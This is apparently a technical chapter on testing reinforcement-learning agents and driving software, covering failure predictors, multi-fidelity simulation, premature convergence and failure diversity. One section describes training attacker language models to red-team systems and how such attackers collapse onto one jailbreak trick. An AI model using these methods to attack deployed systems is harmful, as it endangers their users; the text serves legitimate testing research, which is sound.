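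In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task over many attempts, called episodes, and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The training log contains thousands of failures by weaker versions of the final agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used such logs to find failures in two domains in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). In the first, an agent drives a car in a racing simulator. The test input is the shape of the track, and the agent fails if the car hits a wall. In the second, an agent has to keep a simulated human body standing. The test input is the starting pose, and the agent fails if the head drops below 0.7 m.

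Each test gives only a pass or a fail, with no graded score to guide a search. The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 random tests, although its whole training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Collecting enough failures of that agent to learn a pattern from them would have cost far more than training it did. The researchers learned the pattern from its predecessors instead:

1. For each training episode, take from the log the test input $x$, the outcome, and a description $\theta$ of the agent at that moment. The description records how far training had got and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore.
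2. Drop the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed at almost everything.
3. Train a neural network $f(x,\theta)$ to predict the probability of failure.
4. Draw 1,000 random inputs (10,000 for the humanoid), and run the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability.
5. Repeat step 4 with fresh draws until the agent fails.

The fresh draws protect against errors in the predictor. A search for the single highest prediction might find an input that the network mispredicts, and would then return to it every time.

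Uesato and colleagues explain with a simple model why weak agents can help. Suppose that the true probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ says how hard the input is and $h$ how fragile the agent is. If an early agent is 100 times as fragile as the final one, its log contains 100 times as many failures per episode from which to learn $g$. The network may estimate $h$ badly for the final agent, but that doesn't matter here, because $h$ multiplies every input by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

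The baseline was random testing on the same distribution of inputs. The table gives the median expected number of tests to the first failure across five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction | 198-fold (65–250) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |

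The savings in time are smaller, because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training, testing with the predictor was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where random testing needed 77 hours on average.

These figures are for finding one failure of any kind. Uesato and colleagues also estimated how often each agent fails, using importance sampling with inputs drawn in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root is needed because the same input can pass once and fail the next time. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability took 750 driving tests with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 and 510,000. The savings were about 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. An estimate of the failure rate must cover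 every common kind of failure, whereas a search for one failure can stop at the easiest to find, so these smaller savings are a better guide for a tester who wants to find the whole range of failures.

### When old failures no longer apply

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations. Suppose early versions of a braking controller hit pedestrians at high speed because they brake too late. Further training fixes this but also teaches the controller to ignore slow-moving objects, so the final version hits slow walkers whom every earlier version avoided. A predictor trained on the earlier versions' log would rate drives with slow walkers as safe and use the test budget on high-speed drives. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

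They also tried repeating the inputs on which the agent had failed during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no failures, because the final agent passed on every one of those inputs. But the predictor needed an average of at most 56 tests to find a failure in each of the five agents. The agent that passed on all its earlier failures had evidently learned to handle those particular poses without becoming safe on similar ones.

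*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the assumption on a larger scale by rerunning logged cases on the final agent in three tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright, and driving on a simulated track called DonkeyCar.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in the log, passed by the final agent | 71 | 439 | 227 |
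| Passed in the log, failed by the final agent | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Judging from the rates, about 60% of the recorded failures in parking had disappeared. In DonkeyCar, more failures appeared than disappeared. Some of these changes are noise, because the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators can give different results for the same input and the check used a single rerun.

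The old parking log was a poor list of the final agent's failures, but predictors trained on it still ranked tests for that agent better than a random order would. A random order has an area under the precision–recall curve equal to the failure rate, here 0.014. A small network trained on the log reached 0.061, and DreamTest, the predictor that Xu and colleagues propose, reached 0.120.

### Later work on failure predictors

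Uesato and colleagues' sampling method ranks random inputs without altering them. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that searches for inputs with a high predicted probability of failure. Indago starts from random inputs or recorded failures and improves them through small changes or an evolutionary loop. It uses only the predictor during each search, then runs the final candidate in the simulator. Across parking, humanoid and driving tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method. The failing inputs were about 78% more diverse and the resulting behaviour 74% more diverse.

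The predictors behind this result were weak. In parking, 24% of the cases that the network labelled as failures were real ones, and it recognised 17% of all failures in the held-out part of the log. The figures were 25% and 12% for driving, and 62% and 48% for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella prioritised avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses, because each false alarm wastes a simulator run. This is sensible for a tester who wants many failures but riskier for one who wants different failures, because a kind of failure that the network doesn't recognise gets low scores and the search avoids it. *The Pursuit of Diversity*, a 2025 extension of Indago, adds the difference between inputs as a second objective alongside the predicted probability of failure.

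Xu and colleagues point out that a search that starts from recorded failures may simply return them, and that earlier studies counted these as finds. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures absent from the log. The table shows how many of these failures each method found in 50 tests with the same type of network that Indago uses.

| Search method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
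| Rank random inputs | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Evolutionary search from known failures | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Small improvements to known failures | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

By this count, searching clearly beat ranking only in parking.

DreamTest replaces the network with one that imitates the whole episode. It learns from the log how the agent acts and how the world responds, step by step, then plays out several imagined episodes for each candidate input. If episode $k$ ends at step $t$ with probability $e_{k,t}$ and the predicted chance of failure there is $\hat y_{k,t}$, the score is the average over $K$ episodes:

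$$s(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}.$$

With ten such models averaged and the best search method for each task, DreamTest found 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in 50 tests, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival predictors. The difference on the humanoid task was not statistically significant.

On DonkeyCar, however, evolutionary search with DreamTest found few new failures. About 37 of its 50 tests failed, but 33 of those exactly repeated failures in the log. The other four or so covered, on average, barely more than one type of behaviour, whereas ranking random inputs with the same predictor found 12.2 new failures of nearly five types. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can keep the search close to a known crash, while the errors of a less accurate one let it move away.

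### Running most tests in a cheap simulator

*Fidelity* is how closely a cheaper test reproduces the result of the expensive one. A training run stopped early is a low-fidelity test of the full run, and a simulator with simplified physics is a low-fidelity test of driving software. Borg and colleagues found that even established simulators can give different results for the same test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

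That study looks for failures on which simulators agree, and uses a classifier to skip tests on which they would probably differ. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prediction to save time. It treats the slower simulator as correct and uses the faster one only where the two will probably give the same verdict. The experiments cover two driving systems. Autoware Mini is tested in an emergency-braking scenario, which has the same three inputs as the running example, and in a cut-in, where a slower car moves into its lane. FrenetiX has to change lanes on a busy highway. The slower simulators model sensors and physics in detail. The faster ones give the software the true positions of obstacles and simplify how the car moves, and they run a test between 1.8 and 4 times as fast.

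SimFusion has five steps:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each pair "agree" or "disagree". The study used 592 scenarios in total, which took 1,184 runs.
2. Train a classifier that estimates, from a scenario's inputs, the probability $C(s)$ that the simulators agree on scenario $s$. For the braking scenario it looks up the seven most similar scenarios in the sample.
3. Choose a threshold. Sorokin and colleagues used 0.8. A higher threshold sends more tests to the expensive simulator and misses fewer failures.
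4. Start an evolutionary search with NSGA-II. Whenever it produces a new scenario, run it in the cheap simulator if $C(s)>0.8$ and in the expensive one otherwise. The scores from that run decide whether the scenario survives and breeds.
5. Rerun the failures from the cheap simulator in the expensive one, and count only those that fail there too.

If the seven neighbours in step 2 count equally, at least six must be cases of agreement before the search trusts the cheap simulator.

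The classifier solves an easier problem than a surrogate that predicts scores, because it only has to predict whether better physics and sensors would change the verdict, not how close the car will come to the pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues mention an alternative, MFBO-Drive, which extends Bayesian optimisation to choose the scenario and the fidelity together.

### Failures found and time saved

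The study compares SimFusion with three baselines that use the same evolutionary search. Two of them run every test in a single simulator. The third trains a surrogate on runs from the expensive simulator to predict each test's scores, with a margin of error. If the whole margin falls on one side of the failure threshold, the search accepts the prediction without running the test. Otherwise, it runs the test in the expensive simulator.

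Every method got 3 hours per run for braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for the highway. The table shows the number of failures confirmed in the expensive simulator, averaged over six runs per configuration.

| Method | Braking | Cut-in | Highway | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Expensive simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 | 74 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 | 96 |
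| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 | 156 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as expensive-only testing and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate baseline. Its searches used 3,085 expensive runs in total, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by expensive-only testing. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 20% on the highway to 50% in the braking scenario.

It is less clear why SimFusion did so well. It ran only 14% more tests than expensive-only testing in the braking scenario and slightly fewer in the cut-in, so the extra tests that cheap runs leave time for don't seem to be the main reason. The share of tests that failed rose from about 20% to 60% in the braking scenario and from 40% to 58% in the cut-in.

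To check the classifier's contribution, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. These figures imply that random choice found roughly 1.8 times as many failures as expensive-only testing for Autoware Mini, and 2.2 times as many for FrenetiX. The classifier helps, but most of the improvement remains without it, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the gains come from the learned model and not merely from having two simulators. Random choice may do well because the search compares scores from the two simulators directly, which changes which scenarios survive.

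### What the cheap runs cost

Collecting the paired runs for the Autoware case study took 7.4 hours. Spread over six braking searches, those hours raise the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Sorokin and colleagues report 99 seconds for the surrogate baseline, including its training.

SimFusion finds failures faster than expensive-only testing only if its classifier is reused for at least a second search. If the full 7.4 hours is counted against a single three-hour search, SimFusion takes about 152 seconds per failure, compared with about 142 for expensive-only testing. A tester who plans only one search could therefore skip the paired runs and run the expensive simulator for longer, provided it kept finding failures at the same rate. The 31% saving also shrinks when the paired sample is counted, because that sample required 592 expensive runs, about two fifths of the 1,415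 that the searches saved.

The second drawback is missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the cheap simulator and reran them in the expensive one, where 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the highway tests failed. SimFusion ran about 1,000 braking tests in the cheap simulator over the six searches. If nearly all of them passed and the 20% rate applied to all the passing tests, it missed around 200 failures while finding about 1,480. The searches would also have treated those 200 scenarios as safer than they were and generated fewer new scenarios from them.

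These misses are unsurprising, because the two simulators agree mostly on safe drives. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the paired scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The faster simulator reproduced 11% of the slower one's failures for Autoware Mini and 25% for FrenetiX. The paper is inconsistent about whether missed failures or false alarms were more common. Its text describes missed failures as much more common, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the reverse. The difference matters to testers because a false alarm takes one extra run to rule out, while a missed failure may never be found.

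### More failures, fewer kinds

To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all four methods and clustered them by features of the drive, such as the car's speed and its smallest distance from other road users. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly a method's failures are spread over the clusters. Both are percentages, and higher values mean more varied failures.

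| Method | Braking: coverage | Braking: entropy | Cut-in: coverage | Cut-in: entropy | Highway: coverage | Highway: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 23 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 31 |
| Expensive simulator only | 60 | 80 | 83 | 32 | 77 | 48 |
| Surrogate | 11 | 91 | 17 | 7 | 55 | 54 |
| SimFusion | 94 | 43 | 100 | 34 | 88 | 58 |

In the braking scenario, the surrogate baseline found an average of 164 failures, compared with 76 for expensive-only testing, but it covered only 11% of the clusters, while expensive-only testing covered 60%. An engineer who compared only failure counts would choose the surrogate and miss most of the ways the car can hit the pedestrian. In the highway scenario, the surrogate also found more than twice as many failures as expensive-only testing but covered fewer clusters.

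Entropy ranks the methods differently. In the braking scenario, the surrogate scores highest, at 91%, and SimFusion lowest, at 43%. A method can score well by dividing its failures evenly among very few clusters, as the surrogate did. SimFusion reached nearly every cluster, but most of its failures fell into a few of them. Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion's entropy is 45%, below the surrogate's 51% and expensive-only testing's 53%, although the paper says SimFusion has the highest diversity overall.

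## Premature convergence: how a search settles too early

Most of SimFusion's braking failures fell into a few clusters, and the original *STELLAR* search found many failures of only a few kinds. Evolutionary searches often narrow in this way. *Premature convergence* happens when a search loses variety before finding better or different solutions that exist. A tester can measure the loss of variety during a run, but usually can't know what the search hasn't found.

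The usual measure of convergence checks one *gene* at a time. A gene is one of the values that make up a candidate, such as the pedestrian's speed. De Jong, in *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, counted a gene as converged when 95% of the population (19 candidates out of 20) share the same value for it. A population has converged when all its genes have. Continuous values can be close without being equal, such as speeds of 15.0 and 15.2 m/s, so the tester has to group them first, for example into steps of 1 m/s.

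Whether the convergence is premature depends on the task. For a tester who wants the highest score, it is premature if

$$\max_{x\in T} f(x) < \max_{x\in D} f(x),$$

where $T$ is the set of inputs tested so far and $D$ the set of all possible inputs. For a tester who wants the whole range of failures, it is premature if some failure mode has no example in $T$. A search that stores every test keeps its early failures on file even after the population has converged, but it no longer breeds from them.

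Several other situations look similar:

| Situation | Variety in the population | What more testing could find |
|---|---|---|
| Premature convergence | Lost | A better or different failure |
| Convergence on the true optimum | Lost | Nothing with a higher score |
| System with one failure mode | Lost | More examples of the same failure |
| Stalled search | Still present | Perhaps a better failure, with a different score or method |

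During the run, the tester can distinguish only the stalled search from the other cases. Its candidates still differ, but the best score has stopped rising, for instance because nearby inputs all score the same. In the other three cases, the tester sees a population of near-copies. Restarting from new random inputs can help tell these three apart, though a large region of mild failures can attract one run after another.

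### How fast one candidate takes over

The most common cause is *selection pressure*, the degree to which an algorithm favours high-scoring candidates as parents. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws $s$ candidates at random and keeps the best. Miller and Goldberg point out in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* that the pressure rises with $s$.

The *takeover time* expresses this pressure as a number of generations. Rudolph, a computer scientist at the University of Dortmund, defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that started with one copy of its best candidate contains only copies of that candidate. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, by Goldberg and Deb, introduced the idea but counted only until the best candidate filled all but one of the population's $N$ places.

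Their derivation follows the rest of the population. Let $Q_t$ be the share of candidates in generation $t$ that are not copies of the best. Such a candidate wins a tournament only if all $s$ entrants are of that kind, so

$$Q_{t+1}=Q_t^{\,s}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad Q_t=Q_0^{\,s^t}.$$

At the start $Q_0=1-1/N$, and at takeover $Q_t=1/N$. Taking logarithms gives $s^t=\ln N/(-\ln(1-1/N))$, which for large $N$ is about $N\ln N$. A second logarithm gives the takeover time:

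$$t^*\approx\frac{\ln N+\ln\ln N}{\ln s}.$$

If the search runs $N$ new tests in each generation, the formula gives these values:

| Population | Generations, $s=2$ | Tests, $s=2$ | Generations, $s=4$ | Tests, $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 120 | 3.0 | 60 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 380 | 3.8 | 190 |

With a population of 20 and a limit of 1,000 tests, one candidate could take over the population in the first eighth of the search. A larger population delays this, but each generation then uses more tests.

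The formula does not account for mutation and recombination, which create new candidates, or for chance. In a population of 20 with tournaments of two, a single best candidate has a 13% chance of winning no tournament in the first generation. The takeover time indicates roughly how long the search can run before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates. Goldberg and Deb warn that it is not the time a search needs to reach the true optimum.

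Some algorithms converge faster than the formula predicts. Genitor, an early genetic algorithm, replaces its worst candidate each time it creates a new one. At its strongest setting, copies of the best candidate multiply about 7.4-fold per generation at first, compared with twofold in tournaments of two. Goldberg and Deb suspect that Genitor needed large populations or several separate ones because it converged prematurely. NSGA-II keeps the best of parents and children together, so old copies survive alongside new ones. On the same assumptions, the number of copies would roughly triple per generation and fill a population of 20 in about three generations.

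### Two regions of failure

A made-up version of the braking example shows what a takeover can cost. Suppose that a single score combines how close the car comes to the pedestrian with how fast it is moving, and that the drives fall into four groups:

- Mild failures score 0.6. The car is travelling at 3 to 8 m/s and bumps into a pedestrian who steps out close by. These drives make up 10% of the input space.
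- Severe failures score 1.0. The car is travelling at more than 18 m/s and the pedestrian reaches the lane at exactly the wrong moment. These make up 0.1% of the space.
- Fast near misses score 0.5. They surround the severe failures and make up 5% of the space.
- All other drives score less than 0.5.

An initial population of 20 random drives contains a severe failure in only 2% of runs. On average it contains two mild failures and one fast near miss. The table shows how the expected numbers change under selection alone, using tournaments of two.

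| Generation | Mild failures | Fast near misses | Other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 19.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The near misses multiply at first because they beat the ordinary drives. Once ordinary drives are scarce, the near misses mostly compete against mild failures, which always beat them. By generation 5, the near misses have almost disappeared.

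The search would reach the severe failures through the near misses, since a small change in timing could turn a near miss into a high-speed collision. Over the five generations, selection makes about ten copies of the near misses. If each copy mutates before its test and has a 2% chance of becoming a severe failure, the search finds a severe failure in about a fifth of runs. In the other runs, it has used 100 tests on the five generations and will use most of its remaining tests on variations of a low-speed bump.

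Restarting the search would not reliably reveal the mistake. There is about a one-in-three chance that five independent runs would all settle on the mild failures, and a tester could easily take this as evidence that the system has only one failure mode.

The outcome also depends on the score. If the search scored distance and speed separately, as the OpenSBT demonstration does, a slow collision would not dominate a fast near miss, and NSGA-II could keep both.

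### Random drift

A population can lose variety even when no candidate has an advantage. If an algorithm picks parents at random, some candidates get several copies and others get none, and those with none are permanently lost. Geneticists call this *drift*. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, calculate that about 37% of candidates leave no copy in each generation when an algorithm draws the new population at random with replacement.

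Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes*, derive the rate at which scores become alike. When selection ignores the scores, their expected variance shrinks each generation by the factor

$$1-\frac1N.$$

A population of 10 loses half of its variance after about 7 generations, and a population of 100 does so after 69. Algorithms that replace one random candidate at a time with a copy of another lose variance about twice as fast.

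Gulayeva and colleagues measured how long drift takes to make all members of a population identical. They gave every candidate the same score, switched off mutation and recombination, and ran the algorithm 100 times for each setting. With roulette-wheel selection, which picks parents in proportion to their scores, populations of 100, 200 and 400 took an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or roughly two generations per member. At that rate, a population of 20 would become identical after about 40 generations, or 800 tests.

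When one candidate has a clear advantage, selection makes the population uniform much faster than drift does, so drift matters most when scores barely distinguish candidates. For example, if a search uses only an oracle's pass or fail result, all candidates tie until the first failure. The population still grows more alike, even though the search has produced no information about where failures are. Mutation slows this loss of diversity but doesn't direct the search toward failures.

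Genes that barely affect the score can also converge by accident. Suppose the first collision in a run involves a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s. As copies of that test spread, so does the walking speed, even if other speeds would have worked just as well and one of them leads to a different kind of collision. Goldberg and Deb describe how genes with small effects become fixed this way, either because they were associated early with successful genes or through bad luck. De Jong had already found that such chance effects easily influence simple genetic algorithms, and that changing the settings and the algorithm improved the results considerably.

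### Mutation steps that are too short

Mutation can bring back lost values, but only ones close to those still in the population. In the two-region example, the fastest mild failure has a car speed of 8 m/s and the severe failures begin at 18 m/s. If mutation adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a single mutation would have to add ten standard deviations to get from one region to the other, which in practice never happens. Several smaller mutations don't work either, because a drive at 13 m/s scores worse than the mild failures and loses its next tournament.

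With a standard deviation of 5 m/s, about 2% of mutations from the edge of the mild region would add the necessary 10 m/s. But the starting distance and the pedestrian's speed must also be right, so the probabilities multiply. If three genes must change together and each has a 1% chance of landing on a suitable value, the combination appears once in a million mutations. According to Goldberg and Deb, the wait for mutation to restore a lost combination grows exponentially with the number of genes in it.

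Long steps scatter the children of a good candidate so widely that few land in a narrow region near it, and the search becomes more like random testing. Some algorithms therefore adjust the step during the run, lengthening it when more than a fifth of mutations improve the score and shortening it when fewer do. But near the top of a region of mild failures, almost no mutation improves the score, so the rule keeps shortening the step and the search becomes even less likely to escape the region.

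### A surrogate with too little uncertainty

Bayesian optimisation has no population to converge, but its tests can still cluster in one region. This usually happens because the surrogate predicts a low score somewhere and assigns too little uncertainty to that prediction. Every surrogate makes errors, and an acquisition rule can correct them as long as the stated uncertainty is large enough for the rule to select a test there.

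Suppose the best score so far is 0.6, from a mild failure, and the surrogate predicts 0.1 for a distant input that would score 1.0. If the standard deviation of that prediction is 0.3, the input's expected improvement is about 0.006. An input close to the known failure, with a predicted score of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.05, has an expected improvement of 0.012, so the search tests there first. A few more tests nearby reduce the standard deviation to, say, 0.01 and the expected improvement to 0.0001. The distant input now ranks higher, so the search tests it and finds that it scores 1.0.

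If the surrogate instead gives the distant input a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected improvement there is below $10^{-24}$. A length scale that is too long can make the standard deviation this small. The acquisition rule then won't select the distant input, the one test whose result would correct the surrogate, and the search will keep testing around the mild failure long after those tests have stopped providing new information.

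### Attackers that repeat one trick

Some testers train a language model to write the test inputs. This *attacker model* writes a prompt, the system under test answers, and a judge model scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

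Here $r$ is the judge's score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\pi$ gives the probability that the attacker writes each prompt. The second term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the attacker before this training. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away.

A standard result gives the distribution that maximises this objective. If $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of prompt $x$, then

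$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\bar r(x)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference model uses two tricks equally often, and they score 0.95 and 0.85 on average. With $\lambda=0.1$, the trained attacker uses the better trick 73% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it uses the weaker one about once in 22,000 prompts. Both tricks expose real failures, but almost never using the weaker one is optimal under the training objective, so more training will not undo the collapse.

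Training can also favour whichever trick the attacker used first. In a simplified model where the attacker chooses among separate tricks, each update strengthens a successful trick in proportion to how often the attacker already uses it. If two tricks always work but the attacker uses one ten times as often as the other, the more common trick's weight initially grows ten times as fast.

Wang and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that reinforcement learning raises attackers' success rates but makes their prompts very similar. Their own experiments compare training methods on a grid of 154 cells, which crosses 14 categories of harm with 11 styles of attack. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. Their method, QDRT, trains four attackers on different styles and rewards each for prompts that fit the requested cell. Its coverage was 27.63% better than that of existing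 methods, including REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a method based on GFlowNets, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward.

The existing methods had therefore left cells empty that another attacker could fill, so the gaps were not due only to the systems under test. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because QDRT's rewards use the same categories that define coverage, and its rivals' did not. A cell also counts as covered if it contains any prompt, even one with a low harm score. The comparison is between whole methods, so it does not show how quickly a single attacker narrows during training.

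### Warning signs during a run

A tester can compute several signs of convergence from results the search already has. Only the check on the surrogate needs extra tests.

| Warning sign | When it is a false alarm |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of the population share a value for most genes | Every failure of the system really requires those values |
| The average score has caught up with the best score | Different failures all reach the same maximum score |
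| Far fewer than 63% of candidates become parents, for several generations | The search has just found its first failure and is exploring around it |
| Most new tests are close to earlier ones | The search is tracing the edge of a failure region in detail |
| An attacker's recent prompts fall into one or two styles | The system under test resists all the other styles |
| Random tests often fall outside the surrogate's predicted ranges | The sample is small, or the same test gives different scores |

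The comparison of average and best scores is especially easy to misread in the braking example, because every collision has a distance of zero. A population of twenty quite different collisions therefore has the same average and best distance. The 63% in the third row is the share of candidates that become parents when an algorithm draws at random with replacement, as many times as there are candidates. It applies to tournaments only when the scores tie.

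To check the surrogate, a tester can run 20 random inputs and count how many scores fall outside the ranges that should contain 95% of them. The expected number is one. Three or more would be a warning, though a sound surrogate produces that result about 8% of the time. The surrogate could also pass the check while being completely wrong about the severe failures in the two-region example, because 20 random drives have only a 2% chance of including one of them.

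Measures of variety can also be falsely reassuring. A population may vary widely in genes that don't affect the failure, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. An attacker may reword the same trick in a hundred ways, which is why Wang and colleagues criticise measures based on wording or embeddings. The choice of measure depends on what counts as a different failure.

A tester can't tell from any single sign whether the search converged prematurely or the system has only one failure mode. If most genes have converged and new tests mostly repeat old ones, the tester can use a small part of the budget on tests far from the population. A new failure there proves that the convergence was premature. A series of passes is much weaker evidence that there are no other failure modes, especially if any remaining failures would occupy only a thousandth of the input space.

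### Whether convergence is always a fault

Finding one failure is enough for some purposes. If a company will not release a braking system that can let a car hit a pedestrian at 18 m/s, one reproducible example is enough to block the release. The engineers will then change the software, which may remove other failures or create new ones, so a full list of the old version's failures could soon be out of date. Concentrated testing around one failure also helps them find its cause. A search for the most likely failure is supposed to converge on one answer.

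Relying on one failure is risky because it provides little information about the others. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, criticise falsification methods because a search usually settles on one failure, often the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the others unexplored. In one of their examples, a controller has to keep a pendulum from falling to either side. If falls to each side were equally common and a search converged on falls to the left, an estimate of the failure rate based only on those falls would be half the true value. A repair that prevented only those falls would still leave the system failing half as often as before.

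Finding and repairing failures one at a time can also take longer than finding several in one search. If a system has five failure modes and each search converges on one, the engineers need at least five rounds of searching, repairing and retesting. That may be acceptable for a simulator that takes a minute per test, but not for one that takes over an hour.

The two-region search fails by either standard. A tester who needed only one failure of any kind could have stopped at the first mild collision and skipped most of the 1,000 tests. If the goal was to find the most severe failure, or the whole range, the search kept running tests after it could no longer reach the high-speed collisions.

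## What counts as a different failure

A tester has to decide which failures count as different before judging whether a search has converged too early. Two failures can differ in the input that triggered them, in what the system did, or in the underlying cause. These differences often don't coincide, so the same set of failures can look varied by one measure and repetitive by another.

### Inputs, behaviour and causes

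In the braking example, inputs vary when the drives have different speeds and starting distances. Behaviour varies when the car brakes too late in one drive, releases the brake too early in another and never brakes in a third. A cause is whatever the engineers would have to repair, such as a camera that misses people in dark clothes or a controller that underestimates the stopping distance.

Biagiola and Tonella measured the variety of inputs and the variety of behaviour separately when they tested Indago, because different inputs can lead to the same behaviour. In their parking task, the input has 24 numbers, 20 of which record which spaces are occupied. Moving parked cars at the far end of the car park changes many of these numbers but may not affect how the agent drives.

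Engineers repair causes, so variety of causes usually matters most to them. It is also the hardest to measure, because a simulator records inputs and behaviour, but finding a cause takes debugging. Most studies therefore measure variety of inputs or of behaviour instead. The table shows three cases in which this can mislead.

| Case | Inputs | Behaviour | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six paraphrases of one request get the same wrong answer | Six | One | One |
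| Two requests that differ by one word get different wrong answers | Almost identical | Two | Two |
| A program crashes at the same line after taking different routes | Several | One crash | One or more |

Suppose the in-car assistant ignores the type of food whenever the user asks for a minimum rating. Six paraphrases of a request for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4 would produce six failures, but one repair would remove them all.

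Now suppose the user asks for an Italian restaurant rated *at most* 4, and the assistant suggests an Italian restaurant rated 4.8. The request differs from the earlier one by a single word, but this time the assistant got the food right and the rating wrong. A program that removes near-duplicate prompts would probably delete one of these two failures, and the engineers might never learn about the fault behind it.

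### One crash, many routes

Crashes in ordinary software provide the best evidence on causes, because old programs come with a record of their repairs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) uses that record to define a bug, counting two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal repair stops both crashes. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, produced 57,142 crashing inputs for an old version of cxxfilt, a program that turns compiler-generated C++ names back into readable ones. The researchers ran each input on 812 versions of the program to see which change stopped the crash. Nine repairs accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

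AFL had counted all of these crashes as unique because it compares the paths that inputs take through the code. It treats a crash as unique if the input takes a step that no earlier crashing input took, or skips one that every earlier crashing input took. This rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000.

Another common rule groups crashes by the last few function calls in progress when the program crashed. With three calls, it gave 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is much closer but still about 66 times the true number. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both fell into groups shared with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

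These errors can change which search appears to be better. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a statistically significant difference. It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not significant ($p=0.066$).

### Distance and wording

For prompts, a simple measure of variety is the average distance between embeddings. If $d(x_i,x_j)$ is the distance between failures $i$ and $j$, the average over all pairs of $n$ failures is

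$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j), \qquad d(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of failure $i$, and the distance ranges from 0, when two embeddings point in the same direction, to 1, when they point in opposite directions.

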